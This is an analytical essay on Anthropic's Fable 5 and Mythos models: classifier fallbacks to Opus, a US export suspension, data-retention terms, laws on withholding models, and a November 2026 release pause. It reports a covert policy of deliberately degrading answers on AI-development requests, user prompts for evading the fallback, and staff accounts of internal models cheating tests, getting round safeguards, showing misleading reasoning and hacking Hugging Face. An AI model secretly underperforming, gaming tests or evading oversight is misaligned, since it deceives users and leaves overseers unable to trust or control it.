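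Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The classifier that Anthropic added in July made them stricter, though the company didn't say how much more often it would interrupt harmless coding. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on a test called Apex Sway after its return than in June. The score fell most in observability, the monitoring of running software through its logs and measurements. This would fit a classifier that mistakes log analysis for an attack, but the lower score alone can't show that the classifier caused the drop.

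In September, Anthropic said that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Logan Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, points to a rare measure of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so the safeguards apparently kept Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos could do.

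Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, gives no fallback rate. It reports that Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That gap is much smaller than Kelly's, but it comes from a different test, so it is only weak evidence that the safeguards now interfere less with coding.

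### Why the average misleads

A small chance of a fallback in each session adds up over a long project. If a project takes 20 sessions, each with an independent 5% chance of a fallback, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Cutting the per-session chance by 60%, to 2%, would still leave a 33% chance of at least one.

Real sessions aren't independent, because the sessions in one job usually involve the same code. If nine sessions in ten are web design, with a fallback rate of 1%, and the tenth is security-related, with a rate of 41%, the overall average is still 5%. But over 20 sessions, someone who does only web design has an 18% chance of seeing any fallback, while someone who does only security-related work should expect about eight.

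Those rates are made up, but the real ones are also uneven. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells people who use the model for routine cybersecurity work to "expect high fallback rates". The practitioner in SecurityBrief found that terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" often triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July list classes fixing known flaws as harmless, so many of these blocks were probably false positives. The blocks also affect people who don't think of themselves as working in security, because anyone who maintains a login page or updates an old library will sooner or later paste in a CVE number.

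Some blocks look absurd if you consider only what the user typed. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a complaint from Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable 5 had fallen back on the first turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The headline is wrong, because the 5% figure isn't about greetings. But the classifiers also check files and stored memory, and a disease researcher's files may well have looked like dangerous biology.

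Frequent false alarms may also weaken the safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) predicted that the first document that security teams shared about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for getting around the fallback. If honest professionals use such prompts every day, it is harder for Anthropic's monitors to identify attackers who use them too.

### What a switch does to a long job

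A person in a chat window sees the notice and can decide what to do, but an automated job may run for hours with nobody watching. Opus then continues with a plan that Fable made, which Opus may not be able to carry out, and later steps build on any mistakes it makes.

The best evidence on this comes from Agents' Last Exam, where the change of model often happened partway through a task. The Batch reports these pass rates:

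| Model | Tasks Fable 5 did alone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as fallback | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 24.0% |

On the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. The switch to a weaker model is a likelier explanation than harder tasks, because GPT-5.5 did slightly better when those tasks were included. The effect on the total was small. These figures are best treated as approximate, because the totals imply that Opus took over in about 15% of the scored tasks, not the reported 35%.

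Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable did by itself. The interrupted tasks therefore went no worse than expected from Opus, with no sign here that the handover itself did extra damage. A team that had planned around Fable's abilities would still get performance closer to Opus's.

The change is also easy to miss. Claude Code recorded it as a separate log event, not in the answer text, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Through the API, a program without a fallback can miss a block altogether, because the refusal returns status code 200, which normally means success. If the program checks only that code, it may accept an empty answer and carry on.

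Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. cozypet agrees in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calling the visible switch to Opus close to "the most humane way to enforce a limit". Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, support this view. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback to Opus on and 55.56% when Vals counted refusals as failures.

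### The June suspension for customers

From the evening of 12 June until 1 July, nobody could buy access to Fable 5 from Anthropic or through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds. The US order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. In *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, Willing (2026) treated Anthropic's inability to check who its customers were as a warning to businesses about the AI services they buy.

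Few firms appear to have described publicly how they coped. Claude customers already had Opus 4.8, the obvious stopgap. Switching to it could be as simple as changing the model's name in a program, although prompts and tests written for one model don't always work as well with another. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone can have depended on it yet. The same order would do far more damage now that companies have had months to build on Fable.

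The suspension interrupted outside testing and cut short a free trial promised to subscribers. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans at no extra charge for 14 days, from 9 to 22 June, but subscribers got only four of those days. When the model came back, Anthropic included it for another seven days, for up to half of each customer's weekly usage limit. After that, subscribers had to buy usage credits on top of their subscription. Anthropic restored its own services first, so cloud customers waited longer.

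Safety was only part of the reason for this. Anthropic had planned to move subscribers to credits in June anyway, which it attributed to a shortage of computing capacity.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction, unrelated to hacking, that users weren't told about. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic had designed it to give worse answers.

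*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage from the system card. The listed methods include rewriting the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but users who received a weakened answer had no way of knowing that it had been weakened.

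The policy drew fierce criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that his access had been "rug pulled in an under the table fashion", and called Anthropic anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that labs use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else.

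Goldman reported on 10 June, the day after the launch, that Anthropic had apologised and would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, warning that users might see more false positives after the change. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of such requests among those that visibly fall back to Opus. These requests include work on distributed training systems and on software for certain unusual chips.

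The critics were right about the secrecy. Anthropic's stated reason, that it didn't want to speed up competitors who break its terms, explains why it would block the requests but not why it would hide the block. Hiding the block keeps evaders from learning when to reword a request, but it also makes every bad answer suspect, which affects many more people than the 0.03%. An engineer whose training code fails can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem is hard, or Anthropic has weakened the answer, and may spend days finding out.

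Howard's complaint still applies, because Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it. Goldman also notes that developers had accused the company earlier in the year of quietly changing Claude Code in ways that degraded its performance. Given that history, some customers will probably keep suspecting hidden limits whenever Fable performs poorly.

### Data, money and paperwork

The 30-day retention rule caused the most difficulty for firms that had promised their clients to keep data private. Banks and hospitals couldn't use the model without accepting the terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its secret questions.

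Anthropic's remedy is to let customers hold the data themselves, which shifts some of the expense and work to them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but a customer's cloud provider will bill for storing, reading and transferring the logs. If customers choose fully automated review, their own staff have to investigate the warnings. That suits a company like Stripe, which plans to keep its logs in its own Amazon account and has a security team to read them, but a ten-person firm may have nobody to do it. Firms also have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

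Anthropic's decision to drop its data retention requirement shows that customers have some influence. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the decision came after businesses complained and OpenAI adopted zero retention, so Anthropic risked losing customers by keeping the requirement.

Fable's price mostly reflects the cost of running a large model, and it has fallen. Anthropic cut the charge for rereading already processed text by 75% with Fable 5.1, and the main prices by a fifth with Fable 5.2. The restriction adds smaller charges. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the unfinished output, then pays again for the answer from Opus. At Fable 5.1's prices, a request with 200,000 tokens of input that stops after 20,000 tokens of output wastes up to $3. An agent that ran into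 a hundred such blocks a day would waste up to $300.

Security teams can avoid many of the blocks by getting verified, but that takes time. For a small firm, collecting the documents and meeting the security rules may be harder than waiting for the decision.

Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla has an interest in saying this, since his business benefits when customers use several models, but Anthropic evidently took the complaint seriously enough to loosen the safeguards.

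### What a dependent team can do

The easiest precaution is to record which model answered each request. Without this record, a team can't tell whether a bad week was due to its own code, to Fable or to a string of fallbacks. Testers had to comb through Claude Code's logs to find out afterwards which model had answered. A team that uses the API can avoid this by storing the model's name and the reason each answer ended, which is perhaps an afternoon's work. The team can also use the record to judge whether more laborious precautions are worthwhile, which they probably aren't if two sessions in a thousand fall back.

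It also makes sense for a team to try the fallback model on its own work before being switched to it unexpectedly. Public benchmarks are a poor guide, since Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Fable 5 on one index and much worse on long tasks. Running fifty typical jobs once with each model would show whether Opus can do the work at all. It wouldn't reliably reveal a five-point gap like the one Kelly found, because when scores are around 50%, chance alone can easily move the difference by ten points. The main costs are the tokens and an engineer's time to judge the results.

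Some teams won't need Fable. Mowshowitz thought in June that it was the best public model but advised against using it for many jobs because it was slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8. Anthropic now recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

A second supplier protects a firm against a repeat of the June suspension. Buying Claude through another cloud doesn't help, because Fable went offline everywhere at once and came back later on the clouds. A rival's model such as GPT-5.5 would have worked, since it stayed on sale during the suspension and had scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam. But the US government could issue a similar order to OpenAI, and only an open-weight model running on a firm's own machines is safe from that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which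 came close to Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, would be a reasonable candidate for firms whose rules allow a Chinese model.

Keeping a second supplier's model ready is the most expensive precaution. Companies told Anthropic that they have to notify all their customers and update contracts each time they trust a new supplier with data. Engineers also have to keep prompts and tests working for both models, because a backup that nobody has tried for six months may fail when they need it. A small team whose work can wait three weeks probably needs only an account with a second company and a monthly trial run. Firms also depend on Fable through other companies' software, so Forrester advises them to ask vendors which models that software uses.

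Any team that responds to break-ins benefits from arranging verification early, because even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is a very long wait while an attacker is inside the network. An approved team gets fewer interruptions, but it has to keep following the security rules and, by default, let Anthropic retain its data. Approval also doesn't protect a team against a government order, as the Glasswing partners found in June.

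## Is a lab free to hold a model back?

No general law in the United States requires a company to sell its best AI model, or to sell it to everyone on the same terms. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a private business can normally choose whom it deals with. Telephone and electricity companies often have a legal duty to serve the public, but no American law appears to impose that duty on AI labs.

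Competition law is the main limit on this freedom. The Court's principle in *Colgate* didn't protect refusals meant to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court ruled against a ski company that had stopped offering a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival, though it later described the case as close to the outer limit of liability. A lab would therefore be most at risk if it dominated the market and cut off a competitor it had been supplying. Anthropic's decision in April doesn't look much like this, because it had never sold Mythos Preview and OpenAI had a closely competing model that spring. European law is somewhat stricter, but it also lets a dominant company defend a refusal by showing an objective justification, and a real danger of hacking would be a strong one.

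Labs take a bigger legal risk if they act together. If Anthropic and OpenAI each decide independently to delay a model, those are ordinary business decisions, but an agreement to delay would be a deal between competitors to limit what they sell. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all developers pause related work when one of them finds a dangerous capability, and names competition law as an obstacle.

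Contracts matter more once a lab has started selling. A customer who has paid for a year's use of a particular model may be owed service or a refund, depending on the terms, but someone the lab never offered the model to has no such claim. A lab may prefer hospitals to hobbyists, but discrimination law bars it from turning a customer away because of race.

### What the AI laws add

The newer AI laws mostly regulate how a lab releases a model and leave the lab free not to release it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model they deploy, and tell the state about serious incidents. Supplying a model to selected outside companies can count as deployment, so limiting access to a closed list, as with Glasswing, might not avoid the reporting duty. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January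 2027, is similar. The version legislators first passed also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists both among the transparency laws Anthropic supported and argues that transparency is no longer enough.

The EU AI Act has more force. A company that puts one of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. But the Act doesn't give Europeans a right to buy a model, and a lab can avoid most of these duties by keeping its model out of Europe.

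### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Fable 5 went on sale, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary scheme to review frontier models before release. Anthropic had already been working with the government on such testing for nearly two years. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

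The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers of such models could then choose to give the government access for 30 days before deployment. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for designing this scheme.

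A lab that declines does not violate the order. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for AI models.

But a voluntary scheme can be hard to refuse. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After that, any lab had a strong reason to show the government its model early, even though the order made this voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly calls the order voluntary "in form" but stresses how much machinery it creates. The test is also secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether the government treats similar models alike.

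### Can export controls reach a model on a server?

Export law is easiest to apply to a model's weights, since sending a copy abroad transfers something. It is less clear what Anthropic exports when a customer in Paris types a question and gets an answer from a server in the United States. Most answers are ordinary text that nobody would expect to need an export license. A working exploit might arguably be controlled technology, but the June order covered access to the whole model, including for ordinary uses such as help with spreadsheets.

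A court might find that this goes too far, but a lab can't count on a quick ruling. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company would have to make narrower arguments, such as that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended after 18 days, apparently without a court ruling.

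Export controls only let the government stop a lab from supplying a model. The law that comes closest to compelling supply is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put national-defence orders first. It is doubtful that the Act could force a lab to offer a model it has never sold.

### Bills that would let the government block a release

Congress has moved quickly towards stronger government powers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models,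 but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills as of 4 December: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

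The MONITOR Act would also require approval before every release of an advanced model. Requiring approval differs most from a power to block when the regulator is slow. If the regulator has a three-month backlog, a lab that needs approval has to keep even a harmless model off the market for those three months, while a lab that only faces a possible block may be able to start selling before anyone in government has looked at the model.

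Anthropic has been promoting its own legislation. In October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration there.

In public, Amodei has asked for strong rules. In June he wanted evaluators to be either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He compared the system he wanted to aviation regulation, in which an aircraft has to pass tests before it flies. In November he again called for licensed evaluators and wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

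None of the three bills had become law by 5 December, and any still unfinished when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Johnson reports that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority for the new Democratic majority. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, labs already need something close to government approval, without a statute specifying what they have to prove.

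### Who checks the lab's reasons?

Outsiders can't judge whether a model is too dangerous to sell unless someone independent tests it. AISI did so for Mythos Preview in April and for Fable 5's safeguards in June.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it reportedly declined to submit the model to AISI, although it had given access to similar US organisations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined a second time and that OpenAI might also withhold models.

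AISI's exclusion may have been part of the wider restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, which Oral (2026) reported at the same time in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. But a government laboratory that tests a model for a few weeks uses it very differently from a foreign company that wants to run it every day, so a rule that makes sense for the company needn't apply to the laboratory.

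The United States has filled some of the gap. On 29 September the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

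An auditor hired by the company it inspects has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic has also given three organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. They depend on the company's permission too, but METR has at least published a finding that is uncomfortable for Anthropic. According to ABC News, METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase in speed.

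These checks are mostly designed to catch a lab that releases something dangerous. No one is clearly responsible for catching a lab that exaggerates a danger to win publicity or favour certain customers. Even if an auditor concluded that a withheld model was safe, the lab would still be free not to sell it.

### What the labs have promised about delay

Both labs' safety policies include provisions about competitors. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its commitment to delay models that could cause a catastrophe. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes the new condition from Axios, that the company would hold back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This would allow Anthropic to release a risky model once rivals catch up, but doesn't commit it to doing so. Atlas Daily's conclusion that "all bets are off" at that point goes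 further than the quoted condition.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that withholding a model may protect hardly anyone if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But the clauses weaken a lab's promise when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic's version also leaves the company to judge its own lead over competitors.

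A lot of money is at stake. According to The Next Web, Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale on June 1, called for a coordinated slowdown among labs on June 5, and released Fable 5 on June 9. Later in the year, customer complaints helped persuade it to suspend its data retention rule, so commercial pressure has loosened at least one safeguard.

Shareholders have limited legal power to force a release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Investors can still sell their shares, and staff who hold shares will notice if the price falls.

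Some pressure works in the other direction. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this tactic but objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes everyone else to go faster.

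### The November 2026 delay

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced or confirmed three separate decisions:

| What Anthropic held back | Stated reason | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that catch misuse were not good enough | When the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
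| Pretraining of the next frontier model | Security of the weights and quality of alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

The decision to pause releases most directly concerns misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) rightly led with the pause, while many headlines concentrated on the six weeks. Models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2, stayed available. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This is an unusual admission from a company whose business depends on putting classifiers in front of dangerous models, and it makes the decision more believable. However, his statement includes no target that an outsider could use to tell when the classifiers are good enough.

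Anthropic delayed the start of training from November to January and may extend the delay. Amodei said no security incident or specific concern prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab leads by three months, a six-week delay shortens its lead by almost half. By METR's estimate, Anthropic might give up about as much progress in those six weeks as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

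Outsiders can't easily check how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway. A training run can start late because the chips or data aren't ready, which looks the same as a deliberate delay. Moving staff is better evidence, since it takes people away from building the product. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more, including several senior leaders.

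Anthropic will also voluntarily try waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. He would also have the law block training or deployment when a model passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic has a sensible but self-interested reason to support these stricter rules, since they would bind every lab and spare it from losing ground by acting alone.

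The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, eleven days after they had started trading. The rise isn't good evidence that markets reward caution, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have been impressed by how powerful its unreleased models seemed.

### What the labs' own staff fear

Six days before the essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The Axios report drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

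The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can also teach it to cheat, including by getting round safeguards. Labs have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models show less of that reasoning and sometimes produce a misleading version. Both problems can arise without a malicious customer, so better misuse classifiers wouldn't solve them.

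OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most of the staff think. But Amodei soon confirmed in his essay that Anthropic had paused releases and limited the internal use of one model, which fits the sources' accounts.

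The spokesperson's point also shows that withholding a model has limits, because an unreleased model can do harm without anyone buying or jailbreaking it. According to Mills, an unreleased model was responsible for the hack of Hugging Face earlier in the year.

### Labs or governments?

If labs keep their strongest models for themselves, they decide who benefits from them. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the gap between that version and the public model is as large as Mills's sources say, no university could have done this with only the public model's help. Under one option being discussed, companies would keep frontier models internal and give outsiders only products built on them, for purposes such as science and business. A few executives would then choose which research gets the best tools, and competitors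 would be unlikely to get them. Rules can also entrench these companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

Governments have more legitimacy than labs but make different mistakes. They can act abruptly, as the June directive showed, and when officials are already quarrelling with a company, even a justified decision can look like revenge. Amodei also acknowledges the older objection that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. The government has its own interests too, since the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. A 30-day preview gives the agency a powerful hacking tool that it has reasons to use.

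Amodei proposes limiting any blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the June shutdown, Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" that applies equally to all frontier developers.

Requiring the government to convince a court before blocking a model might have prevented the June shutdown, but it could take too long if criminals were already using a serious jailbreak. A short emergency block followed by a proper hearing would deal with both problems fairly well. American courts already use a similar measure, the temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side but normally expires within 14 days.
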